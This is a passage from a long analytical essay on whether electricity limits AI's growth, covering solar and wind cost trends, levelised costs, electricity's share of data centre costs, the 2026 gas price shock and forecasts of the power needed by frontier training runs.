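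Her tenfold growth starts from 5 GW in 2025, which is probably too low. Starting from 15 GW, reaching 50 GW by 2030 would take a little more than threefold growth, and the same growth over the next five years would bring the total to about 170 GW in 2035. That is still an eighth of all the generating capacity the United States has today, and the 2030 forecast may also be too low. So the December essay's view could hold for the next few years but fail in the 2030s, unless companies start building power plants well before they have the chips to use them.

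One could count idle equipment to tell which limit binds at a given time. Chips stored for lack of a site with power suggest a power shortage, while halls with power and cooling but no chips suggest a chip shortage. Companies seldom publish either count, and both are easy to misread. Stored chips may be waiting for a building or a cooling system rather than for power. A half-empty hall may be normal, since the IEA notes that data centre operators often request a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the site over time.

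The evidence is incomplete and mixed. In the United States, nearly half of the 12 GW of data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation, which NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* attributes to shortages of transformers and other electrical equipment. But developers announce more than they expect to build, so some of those sites might never have opened anyway. Microsoft is also installing new chips faster, which suggests that fewer of them are waiting for power.

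Another clue is how long companies keep their old chips. A company short of power should retire them early, because a newer chip does more with the same electricity. A company short of chips should keep using them alongside new ones, and their resale price should hold up. If companies were short of money, they would cancel chip orders and building leases at the same time, leaving idle chips and empty buildings, and both would get cheaper.

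## The case that cheap solar and wind will make energy plentiful

If power becomes AI's main limit again in the 2030s, companies and governments have several years to build new supply. Writers who expect energy to become plentiful think solar and wind will provide much of it, at prices that keep falling. Suleyman and Bhaskar, for example, write that solar fell from $4.88 per watt in 2000 to 38 cents in 2019. In 2023, they predicted that renewables would be the world's largest source of electricity by 2027.

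The case depends on solar power coming from manufactured equipment rather than fuel. A gas plant needs gas for as long as it runs, and drilling more wells doesn't reliably make gas cheaper. A solar farm has no fuel bill, so most of its cost is equipment, construction and interest, and manufacturers tend to make equipment more cheaply as they make more of it. The energy writer Austin Vernon adds in *The Marginal Energy Source's Past* that people can use solar at any scale, from charging a cordless drill to running an aluminium smelter, and that sunlight is spread far more widely than fossil fuels. He also cites an estimate that a modern panel yields about 30 times the energy used to make it.

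The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, whose predictions Physics Today summarised, expects cheap energy to make seawater drinkable at a reasonable cost and to let farmers grow vegetables in glass buildings near their customers. A New York Times article by David Wallace-Wells is headlined "What Will We Do With Our Free Power?" Robert Bryce, in *More Solar Silliness In The New York Times*, calls this hype and points out that he needed three subsidies for his own rooftop panels. His roof is weak evidence about large solar farms, though, because analysts estimate the farms' costs without subsidies.

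Calling this energy "free" confuses its marginal cost with its average cost. Once a solar farm is running, another kilowatt-hour costs its owner almost nothing. But investors won't build the farm unless they expect to recover their money, and the levelised cost of electricity (LCOE) is the average price at which they would. Energy can therefore become plentiful in the way these writers expect only if the LCOE keeps falling and buyers want the power when the sun shines or the wind blows.

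### Wright's law and the cost of solar

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time a factory's total output doubled. Economists have since found the same pattern in many other products. Wright's law puts it this way:

cost = C₀ × (cumulative output ÷ initial output)⁻ᵇ

C₀ is the cost at the start, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. Cumulative output means everything made so far, not the output of one year. When it doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2⁻ᵇ, so the percentage fall for each doubling, called the learning rate, is:

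learning rate = 1 − 2⁻ᵇ

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables, collects the costs of projects around the world. According to its latest survey, by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a large solar farm cost $5,399 per kilowatt to build in 2010 and $667 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Over the same period the world's solar capacity grew from about 40 GW to 2,393 GW. The learning rate follows in three steps:

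1. Capacity grew 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings, while the cost fell to 0.124 of its starting value.
2. b = −ln(0.124) ÷ ln(60) ≈ 0.51
3. The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.51) ≈ 30%.

This estimate uses only the first and last years. Dardour and colleagues fitted a curve to their project data and got learning rates of 34% for solar and 25% for onshore wind. The usual figure for panels alone is about 20%, which Scientific American's *AI’s Power Needs Will Destroy the Renewable Energy Revolution* calls Swanson's law. Forecasts depend heavily on which rate is used. Two more doublings would cut costs by 36% at a learning rate of 20%, and by 56% at 34%.

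Wright's law describes a correlation that experience may not fully explain. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so some of the growth in output results from the falling cost. Prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to experience. Between 2022 and 2024, the price of solar panels dropped by about two-thirds, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling near or below the cost of production. That part of the decline could reverse.

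Even at a constant learning rate, costs fall more slowly as the industry grows, because each doubling of capacity takes longer. The world took less than two years to double its solar capacity from 40 GW. It added 511 GW in 2025, and at that pace the next doubling would take nearly five years and the one after it more than nine. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects annual installations to dip slightly in 2026, the first drop in its records, before growing again. If the world kept adding 511 GW a year and the learning rate stayed at 30%, solar farms would cost 44% less to build in 2035 than in 2025. Dardour and colleagues expect a similar fall, to $351 per kilowatt.

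Panels are also no longer the largest part of the cost of building a solar farm. In the countries that IRENA surveyed, panels and inverters (which convert a panel's direct current into the alternating current the grid uses) made up only 35% of that cost on average. The rest goes to frames, cables, grid connections, labour and permits, so even free panels and inverters would cut the cost by only about a third. Woodwell Climate's *Crucial industries could be uncompetitive without renewable power* forecasts that solar power will become more than 90% cheaper than coal power. Power from new American coal plants costs about $125 per megawatt-hour (MWh), so solar would have to cost less than $12.50. Saudi Arabia has already received a bid of $12.90, but few places have so much sun and such cheap construction and loans.

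### Whether anyone can forecast these costs

Most past forecasts of solar's cost were far too high. In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Greg Nemet recalls that when he began to study solar in 2002, most people dismissed the idea that it was a serious answer to social problems. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) collected 2,905 projections, made with the large models that climate economists use, of how fast solar's cost would fall between 2010 and 2020. The cost fell by 15% a year, while the projections averaged 2.6% and none exceeded 6%.

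Way and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They took Wright's law and added a random shock to each year's change:

change in log cost = −b × (change in log cumulative output) + shock

The shocks accumulate, so the range of possible costs widens further into the future. The method bases the size of the shocks on how erratically each technology's cost has moved in the past.

The researchers tested the method on records of more than 50 technologies. For each of many past years, they made a forecast using only the data available by then and compared it with what happened next. The usual models are seldom tested this way. The errors were about as large as the method had predicted, which suggests that its ranges are realistic.

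They then forecast the cost of running the world's energy system under three scenarios. In the fast one, solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) keep growing at recent rates for about a decade, then replace most fossil fuels by mid-century. In the others, the change happens slowly or not at all. The fast scenario would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with keeping fossil fuels, even without counting the damage from climate change, whereas most earlier studies had treated speed as an added expense. After inflation, the prices of coal, oil and gas have shown no lasting downward trend in more than a century, while each additional solar farm helps to make later ones cheaper.

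These forecasts are the best evidence for the abundance view, since the method has a track record and the scenarios include storage and larger grids. However, they give the likely cost of solar only if the world installs a certain amount, and they can't show whether Virginia will issue the permits. The projected savings are also global and by 2050, so they are little help to a company that needs power in 2028.

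### What new power plants cost now

In 2025 the average levelized cost of electricity from new projects worldwide was $44 per MWh for solar, $33 for onshore wind and $78 for offshore wind, according to Dardour and colleagues. The solar figure has fallen by 89% since 2010, when it was $408. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity at a lower cost than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have in the same market.

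The cost of solar power has stopped falling for now. It was $43 per megawatt-hour in 2023 and 2024, and $44 in 2025. BloombergNEF, which uses a different method, had forecast a fall to $35 but found a 6% rise to $39 (PV Tech, 2026). Solar farms became 6% cheaper to build in 2025, but the average capacity factor of new farms fell from 17.4% to 16.5%, partly because developers are expanding into less sunny regions. That drop alone raises the cost per megawatt-hour by more than 5%. Loans also became more expensive in China, where the government stopped guaranteeing the price that new solar farms receive.

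The pause doesn't disprove Wright's law. Capacity grew by 27% in 2025, which at a learning rate of 30% should have cut construction costs by about 12%, twice the actual fall. Way and colleagues' method allows for shocks of this kind. Panel prices also stalled in the mid-2000s, when silicon was scarce, and then fell steeply. But prices may rise further before any similar fall. China ended a tax refund on exported panels in April 2026, silver has become more expensive, and investment in clean-energy factories has roughly halved since 2023.

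Chinese costs also largely determine the world averages, because China installs more than half of all new solar and wind. Excluding China, the averages are $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind. Solar costs $62 in the United States, compared with $36 in China, and a solar farm costs $1,180 per kilowatt to build, more than twice the $533 it costs in China. Dardour and colleagues attribute the difference to import tariffs, permit and grid-connection delays, and higher costs for everything other than the panels.

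American costs have risen for several years. Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an investment bank's annual survey, puts the average cost of power from large solar farms at $69 per MWh, up from $36 in 2021. Some of the rise is general inflation, because Lazard doesn't adjust past figures for it. The bank also blames tariffs, high interest rates and more expensive equipment. Lazard calculates that power from the same solar farms costs $53 per MWh if investors require a return of 4.2% and $83 if they require 10%.

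The newest surveys also cover the main alternatives. *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), estimates costs for plants opening in 2031.

| New plant, dollars per MWh | World average, 2025 (Dardour and colleagues) | United States, 2026, without subsidies (Lazard) | United States, 2031, after any tax credits (EIA) |
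|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 33 | 37–99 | 57 |
| Solar | 44 | 40–98 | 58 |
| Offshore wind | 78 | 105–167 | 119 |
| Geothermal | 89 | 67–111 | 40 |
| Gas, combined-cycle | not given | 51–129 | 77 |
| Nuclear | not given | 175–255 | 88 |

Solar's closest fossil-fuel competitor in the United States is the combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine and uses the waste heat to drive a second one. The EIA's $77 figure is based on a federal rule that would keep most such plants from running more than 40% of the time. Without the rule, the EIA puts the cost at about $56, slightly less than solar or wind. Dardour and colleagues put American gas at $53, also less than American solar, but gas in Italy, Germany and Japan at nearly $100. So new solar is cheaper than new fossil-fuel power in most of the world, but perhaps not in the United States, which is building the most data centres.

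Gas power is also getting more expensive, partly because of data centres. They have added to a worldwide shortage of turbines, which has roughly doubled the cost of building a combined-cycle plant, to about $2,400 per kilowatt in the United States. Utility Dive (2026) reports a forecast that turbines will cost almost three times as much at the end of 2027 as they did in 2019.

Estimates for nuclear power differ most. Lazard's range comes from the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which ran far over budget. The EIA assumes newer designs and subtracts a tax credit. Interest matters even more for nuclear than for solar because reactors take longer to build. Lazard's average is $130 at a 4.2% return and $291 at 10%. Restarting a closed reactor costs about $71 by Lazard's estimate, but few closed plants are fit to reopen. Lazard estimates $214 for the small modular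 reactors that several companies are designing, but calls that figure highly illustrative.

Geothermal plants use underground heat and can run at any hour, but suitable sites are scarce. New methods crack hot, dry rock so that water can circulate through it, which would make many more sites usable. Lazard estimates that electricity from such a plant costs $107 per megawatt-hour today. The IEA thinks costs could fall by as much as 80% by 2035, according to Dardour and colleagues, and wells at some American projects already cost less than half what they used to.

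### How much of the world's electricity renewables supply

Sources differ on whether renewables have already overtaken coal in electricity generation or are about to. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, dates the change to 2025. Argus Media gives Ember's totals as 10,730 TWh from renewables (34% of the world's electricity) and 10,476 TWh from coal (33%). *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) reports that coal had not had the smaller share since 1919. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the IEA describes 2025 as a near tie and expects renewables to lead in 2026. Both dates are at least a year earlier than 2027, when Suleyman and Bhaskar predicted renewables would overtake coal.

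The "renewables" in their prediction include hydropower, which still produces more than either solar or wind, so the prediction was less bold than it may sound. In December 2022, the IEA expected solar to have the largest capacity of any electricity source by 2027, which The Peak, a newsletter, reported as solar becoming the largest source of electricity. In 2025, solar produced 2,778 TWh, about a quarter as much as coal, because nights and clouds reduced the average output of its 2,393 GW of panels to around 300 GW.

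The IEA has often underestimated solar. In 2009 it projected that the world would have 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had almost ten times as much by the end of 2025. For years the agency's main scenarios showed annual installations levelling off, while actual installations kept rising.

The IEA's forecasts of renewables' share of electricity have been more accurate, and have sometimes been too high. In early 2023 it expected renewables to supply 35% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Common Dreams, and the actual share was 33% or 34%. Solar grew quickly, but rainfall and wind were poor in some regions, and total demand for electricity, against which the share is measured, rose by 4.4% in 2024.

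The IEA now forecasts that renewables and nuclear power will together supply about half of the world's electricity by 2030. Its *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that solar and wind will rise from 17% of the total to 27%. Coal would shrink slightly but remain the largest single source. If the IEA is underestimating solar again, coal could decline faster.

Renewables are growing fast enough to matter for AI's electricity supply. Solar output rose by about 600 TWh in 2025, which is more than all the world's data centres used that year. Data centres would have had to more than double their consumption in one year to use all of that increase, though Scientific American warns that AI could consume the gains from cheap solar.

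Most of the new supply went to other uses, such as factories, air conditioning and electric cars. World electricity demand grew by 849 TWh in 2025. Solar and wind met 99% of the increase, and fossil-fuel generation fell by only 0.2%. So far, renewables have kept up with growing demand without creating a general surplus. A large surplus would require renewables to grow considerably faster than demand, or fossil fuels to stay in use alongside them.

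### What the levelised cost leaves out

The usual objection to the abundance view is that LCOE mostly leaves out when the electricity arrives and what it costs to deliver. The EIA calls direct comparisons of LCOE between technologies "misleading". It pairs each plant's cost with an estimate of its value, which is what the grid would otherwise spend to get the same electricity and reliability elsewhere. Developers have good reason to build only where the value exceeds the cost.

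The EIA forecasts that new solar in the United States will have an average LCOE of $58 in 2031, and new onshore wind $57. Yet it expects developers to add a good deal of wind that year and hardly any solar, because in some regions another wind farm is worth more to the grid than another solar farm.

Solar loses value as it spreads because all the panels in a region produce at the same time. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the highest solar output in Texas rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to almost 30 GW in September 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the value of electricity at 1 p.m. fell from 92.9% to 38.7% of its value in the most expensive hour of the day.

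Suppose the most expensive hour stays at $60 per MWh. A solar farm that sold all its output at 1 p.m. would have earned about $56 per MWh in 2020 and $23 in 2025. With an LCOE of $44, it would have gone from a profit of about $12 per MWh to a loss of about $21, even though its own costs hadn't changed. Real farms also sell in the morning and late afternoon, when prices are higher, so their loss would be smaller. But the example shows why solar may have to keep getting cheaper to remain worth building. It also shows the problem with "free power", since investors stop adding panels if the midday price falls to zero.

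In some markets the price of electricity already falls below zero at times, so producers pay others to take it. The IEA says this is becoming more common and sees it as a sign that the power system isn't flexible enough.

A grid also needs enough capacity for the hours when solar produces little. Lazard estimates the cost of making up the difference. It takes the share of a solar farm's capacity that grid planners count towards peak demand, as PJM does, and charges the farm for buying the rest from a firm source:

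extra cost per MWh = (1 − share counted as available) × yearly cost of firm capacity ÷ yearly output

In Texas, one kilowatt of solar capacity produces 1.93 megawatt-hours a year, and planners count 17% of that capacity as available. The owner would have to buy the other 0.83 kilowatts from a firm source. At about $144 per kilowatt a year, the price implied by Lazard's result, this would cost $120 a year, or $62 per megawatt-hour of solar. That would raise the cost of Texas solar from $73 to $135 per megawatt-hour, slightly above the top of Lazard's range for gas.

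On the other five American grids that Lazard examined, the extra cost is between $26 and $37, and the total is between $92 and $123. Those totals are within the range for gas but well above the cheapest gas plants. The comparison is a little unfair to solar because gas plants also break down or run short of fuel in cold weather, and Lazard doesn't include the cost of those failures. Lazard also doesn't give the price of supplying one customer from solar at every hour, which would require much more storage.

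New transmission lines also add to the cost. The IEA estimates that the world spends about $400 billion a year on grids and will have to spend roughly 50% more by 2030 to meet demand. Customers pay for this through their bills, so their electricity can get more expensive even as solar farms get cheaper.

Supporters of solar reply that low midday prices encourage investment in batteries, because owners can buy electricity cheaply at noon and sell it for more in the evening. A wider price gap strengthens that incentive. Texas had almost no battery storage in 2020 and 8.6 GW by October 2025. In California, where batteries often become the largest source of supply at night, power plants used 25% less gas in 2024 than the year before, according to Science Friday's *Solar Energy Is Not Just Good For The Earth—It’s Practical*, an extract from a book by the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

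Battery costs are also falling, as solar costs did. A large battery that can discharge for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage to install in 2025. Dardour and colleagues put that at 30% less than in 2024 and 95% less than in 2010. Developers now pair around a quarter of new large solar farms with batteries, and at the best sites the combination can supply nearly constant power for less than $85 per MWh. The United States is again an exception. Lazard found that storage there became more expensive in 2026, after tariffs cut developers off from cheap Chinese cells.

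Four-hour batteries can move electricity from noon to evening, but they can't cover a week of cloud or the difference between summer and winter. A grid can fill those gaps with wind, hydropower, nuclear plants or gas. As solar and storage grow, the grid needs the gas plants for fewer hours, but keeping them ready still costs money.

The evidence therefore supports a more limited abundance, with electricity very cheap in sunny hours and considerably more expensive at other times. Factories that can stop at sunset would gain most. Data centre owners can't afford to leave chips idle at night, so they will usually pay for storage or a second source of power.

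## How much of the cost of AI is electricity

Whether data centre owners can afford that extra power depends on electricity's share of their total costs. In 2026 Epoch AI modelled a typical large American data centre, with 1 GW of computing equipment built around Nvidia's GB200 chips. It would cost about $8.5 billion a year, with electricity making up around 7%.

### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

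The electricity bill follows in four steps:

1. Cooling and power conversion add 14% to what the computing equipment uses (a PUE of 1.14), so the site would draw 1.14 GW at full load.
2. On average the equipment runs at 71% of its maximum, which brings the draw down to 0.81 GW.
3. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to 7.09 TWh.
4. At 8.34 cents per kWh, 7.09 TWh costs $591 million.

The price is what American industrial customers paid in 2024, weighted towards the states with the most data centre projects. The 71% is an average of four estimates, and it doesn't affect the conclusion much. Even if the equipment ran at full power all year, the electricity bill would be $833 million, less than a tenth of the total.

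Most of the other costs are for things the owner buys at the start, mainly servers, networking and the building. To compare them with a yearly electricity bill, Epoch AI converts each purchase price into equal yearly payments, much like those on a mortgage:

yearly cost = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the discount rate and n is the equipment's life in years. The part that multiplies the purchase price is the capital recovery factor. At 8% over five years it is 0.25, so $1 billion of servers costs $250 million a year. Dividing the price by five would give only $200 million, because it leaves out the return investors require. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

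The lifespan of the chips affects this estimate more than any plausible error in the electricity bill. If the computing equipment lasted three years, the total cost would be about $13 billion a year and electricity's share would fall to 4.5%. If it lasted seven, the total would be about $7 billion and the share would rise to 8.4%.

With everything else in the model unchanged, higher electricity prices have these effects:

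| Price per kWh | Electricity bill | Total yearly cost | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| 16.68 cents (double) | $1.18 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| 30 cents | $2.13 billion | $10.0 billion | 21% |

Doubling the price of electricity adds 7% to the total cost, and a price of 30 cents adds 18%. Some companies already pay prices close to the one in the bottom row of the table. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. At three times the American price, the same data centre would cost about 14% more to run. That is a reason to build elsewhere, but a company with a strong reason to be in Britain could probably afford the extra cost.

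### Energy in the cost of earlier models

Electricity was also a small part of the cost of training earlier models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run, counting only hardware and energy, for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models that had used the most computation at the time.

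A developer can use its chips again after a training run, so the researchers charged each run only for the value the hardware lost while it lasted. They assumed that this value falls by about 28% a year, because newer chips do more for the same money. They calculated the energy cost as follows:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power of the hardware × average share of that power in use × PUE × hours of use

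Developers rarely publish the third input. The researchers used several sources to estimate it at 75% for graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells, and 43% for Google's TPUs.

Energy averaged 9% of the cost of a final training run. Chips made up 44%, and the rest went to other server parts and networking. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments, failed attempts and the pay of research staff. Energy's share was then between 2% and 6%, largely because staff pay made up 29% to 49%.

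Data centres have grown much larger since then. The most power-hungry model in the study, Google's Gemini Ultra, needed about 35 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what Epoch AI's 1 GW site would draw at full load. Energy's share of the cost has stayed in the same range because a developer that uses thirty times as many chips pays about thirty times as much for both chips and electricity. The 9% and the 7% aren't strictly comparable, because the 2026 model includes the building, land and taxes, which the older estimate leaves out, and covers a year of running a data centre rather than one training run.

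Cottier and colleagues warned that electricity could be hard to obtain even though it is a small share of the cost, and they expected that regulation and logistics might cause bottlenecks.

### What a gigawatt earns

Even a small cost can wipe out a thin profit, so the electricity bill also has to be compared with revenue. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis report (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), estimates that a company renting out AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. Dividing that revenue by the 7.09 TWh in Epoch AI's model gives $1.41 to $1.69 per kWh, or 17 to 20 times the price of the electricity.

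We can use the two estimates to calculate how expensive electricity would have to become before a new data centre was no longer worth building. At $10 billion in revenue, the owner has $1.5 billion left after all costs, including the investors' return. That is 21 cents per kWh over 7.09 TWh, so the electricity price could rise from 8 cents to about 29 cents. At $12 billion in revenue, the limit is about 58 cents.

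It would take a much higher electricity price to shut down an existing data centre than to deter a new one. The owner has already paid for the chips, so switching them off makes sense only if their revenue no longer covers electricity and other running costs, which would take a price of more than $1 per kWh. Electricity prices could therefore discourage some new projects in countries where power is expensive, but they are far below the level that would stop AI's growth in the United States.

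Revenue is less certain than cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at nearly $200 million a month for a new 100-megawatt site, which per gigawatt is about twice the SemiAnalysis estimate. They assume each chip rents for $10 an hour, close to what customers pay without a long contract, and expect revenue to fall steeply as newer chips appear. If rental prices dropped far enough, electricity would matter more. At $10 billion in revenue, a 15% fall would eliminate the profit, as would electricity at three and a half times its present price.

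### Why companies pay for speed

Suppose a company has bought all the equipment for a 1 GW site and then waits six months for power. It saves the electricity bill but still bears most of the other $7.9 billion of yearly costs, so the delay costs it nearly $4 billion. Paying double for electricity would cost an extra $591 million a year, and it would take more than six years for that to add up to the cost of the delay.

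But chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a company that sees a delay coming may be able to put off buying them. It then loses less, because it postpones its largest expense along with its revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model this case for a 100-megawatt American site over twelve years and add an estimate of what the business would be worth afterwards. Discounting future profits at about 6% a year, they get a value of roughly $10 billion.

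| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs 50% more | $221 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |

The researchers conclude that time matters most and that companies should be willing to pay at least double the American price for electricity to open a year sooner. Speed has a smaller advantage here than in the example with idle chips. Permanently doubling the electricity price does more damage than a six-month delay and only about a fifth less than a one-year delay. But a company that uses on-site generators, whose electricity often costs much more than the grid's, may need them only until its grid connection is ready, so it wouldn't pay the higher price for twelve years.

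Pandey and colleagues say that opening a 400-megawatt data centre six months early is "worth billions". By their revenue estimate, the site would take in $2 billion to $2.4 billion in that time. Scaling up the Carnegie figure gives about $1.4 billion, which is lower mainly because it subtracts costs and treats the revenue as postponed rather than lost. Both sums are far larger than the site's electricity bill for those six months, about $118 million.

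### The gas price shock of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait. Gas prices rose by around 70% in Europe and Asia. Electricity prices tend to follow gas prices, because gas plants often supply the last and most expensive units of power that a grid needs.

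Some commentators expected serious trouble for AI. The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026) warned that the large technology companies' $1.15 trillion of planned construction depended on cheap energy, especially gas, which supplies about 40% of the power for American data centres. The World Economic Forum (2026) called electricity the "number one chokehold" on AI's expansion and thought the crisis would change which countries could power and finance it.

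Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April, predicted much less damage. It argued that existing data centres would keep running, but that a 10% to 20% increase in total costs might stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia. It also expected chip factories to cope. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, uses about 8% of Taiwan's electricity but spends only around 3% of its revenue on it.

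The 2026 cost model shows how large a price rise those cancellations would require. American electricity would have to become about two and a half times as expensive to add 10% to total costs, and nearly four times to add 20%. Where electricity costs 25 cents, as it does for British industry, a 70% rise would add about 13% to total costs. Epoch AI's concern was therefore reasonable for Europe if electricity prices rose as much as gas prices.

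Electricity prices rose less than that. The IEA reports that wholesale prices in the European Union and Japan were a little over 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Extra gas from North America had eased the shortage, and some power companies had switched to coal. In the 25-cent example, a 30% rise adds 5% or 6% to a data centre's costs, and probably less in practice, because the wholesale price is only part of what a customer pays.

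American wholesale prices barely changed. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not bid up the domestic price. The country's reliance on gas, which The Star raised as a concern, turned out to be an advantage.

Companies kept building data centres. In the spring, the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reported that five large technology companies had capital spending of more than $400 billion in 2025, and projected a further 75% rise in 2026. Microsoft continued to add a gigawatt of capacity each quarter. In September, Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, although its analysis runs to 2028 and so includes unfinished capacity.

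This is good evidence against the more alarming forecasts, but it is a weak test of what expensive electricity does to AI. The country with the most AI data centres had no price shock, and projects could have been cancelled in Europe or Asia without a visible effect on worldwide totals.

The war could also raise costs through interest rates. The Information argued in March that the indirect effects of expensive oil, such as inflation, mattered more to AI developers than the price of fuel. A calculation using the capital recovery factor supports this. Raising the discount rate from 8% to 10% adds about 5% to the yearly cost of servers that last five years, and servers are the largest expense. A 30% rise in American electricity prices would add only 2% to the total cost.

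In the Gulf, the danger to data centres came from missiles, insurance costs and shipping delays. Phillips-Robins and colleagues had ranked the United Arab Emirates slightly ahead of the United States as a place to build. They estimate that, even with no change in the price of electricity, the Emirates would fall 1.7% behind the United States in a short war and 7.8% in a long one. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the Gulf states to continue pursuing AI regardless.

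### If chips become cheap

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI largely because chips are so expensive, and this may not last. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy, because robots would make chips and networking equipment ever more cheaply, whereas "an electron is an electron" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman tied the prediction to automated data centre production.

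The claim's arithmetic is correct. If everything except electricity became ten times cheaper, the 1 GW site's other costs would fall from $7.9 billion to $0.79 billion a year. Its electricity bill would still be $0.59 billion, so electricity's share of the total cost would rise from 7% to 43%. Doubling the price of electricity would add 43% to the total cost, and a site that paid three times the American price would cost 86% more to run, compared with 14% more now. Cheap electricity would become one of the main reasons to choose a location.

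Part of that fall could come from competition alone. In Epoch AI's illustration, a chip that Nvidia sells for $40,000 costs its suppliers about $5,000 to make, and the rest is profit and Nvidia's own expenses. Even if buyers paid only $5,000, the price of chips would fall eightfold, not tenfold, and the building and other equipment would have to become cheaper too.

So far there is little sign of such a change. Chips have become much cheaper for the computation they do, but electricity's share depends on what they cost for each watt they draw:

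cost per watt = computation per watt ÷ computation per dollar

Cottier and colleagues used a trend in which computation per dollar grows by about 38% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that computation per watt grows by about 40%. Because these rates are nearly equal, a gigawatt of new chips costs roughly as much as a gigawatt of old ones, though it does far more computation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that the two trends roughly cancel, with high uncertainty. For Altman's prediction to come true, the price of computation would have to start falling considerably faster than the energy used per computation.

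Even then, expensive electricity would not make AI more expensive than it is today. With other costs at a tenth of their present level and electricity at 30 cents per kWh, the 1 GW site would cost $2.9 billion a year, about a third of what it costs now. At the present price of electricity, running only at midday on cheap solar power would not save money. The reduced other costs would come to 11 cents per kWh if the site ran around the clock, but 33 cents if it ran for only a third of the hours. The extra 22 cents is more than double the 8.34 cents that electricity costs now, so running only at midday would cost more even if midday power were free. If round-the-clock electricity cost 30 cents, running only at midday would be cheaper as long as midday power cost less than about 8 cents.

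## How fast AI's demand for electricity is growing

Electricity is a small part of AI's costs, but AI companies need much more of it every year. Demand is growing fastest for the largest training runs. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report that Epoch AI prepared for the non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), estimates that the power these runs need has grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster of computers that drew 22 megawatts. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 in a data centre with a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts.

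### Power for the largest training runs

Developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. Power has grown more slowly for two reasons. Leading AI chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, and training runs have become about 26% longer each year. A longer run spreads the work over more days, so it needs fewer chips at once. Dividing by both gives the growth in power:

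growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in length of run)

4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.27

So the power for the largest runs slightly more than doubles each year.

EPRI expects training runs to lengthen more slowly from now on, by only 10% to 20% a year. Many recent runs took around 100 days, and a run longer than 14 or 15 months makes no sense, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and finish at the same time with a better model. The forecast also assumes that efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year, where the higher figure includes a switch to less precise arithmetic. With computation growing 4.2-fold a year, power would grow 2.6-fold a year, and probably between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold.

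Small differences in the rate add up over five years. The trend line stood at about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025, which leads to these figures:

| Yearly growth in power | Largest training run at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2.2-fold (the trend since 2018) | 4 GW |
| 2.6-fold (central estimate) | 9.5 GW |
| 2.9-fold | 16 GW |

According to EPRI's summary, a single training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030, the bottom of this range. In July 2026, Ostrovsky wrote that training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. He doesn't explain how he got this figure, but it is close to the central estimate, so the two figures probably reflect different growth rates rather than new evidence. Either would be hard to supply at one site, since the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could spread a run across several data centres linked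 by fibre-optic cable, as Google has done on a smaller scale.

Data centre construction has roughly matched the forecast. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Anthropic expected a single training run to use 5 GW in 2028, while EPRI expects 1 to 2 GW.

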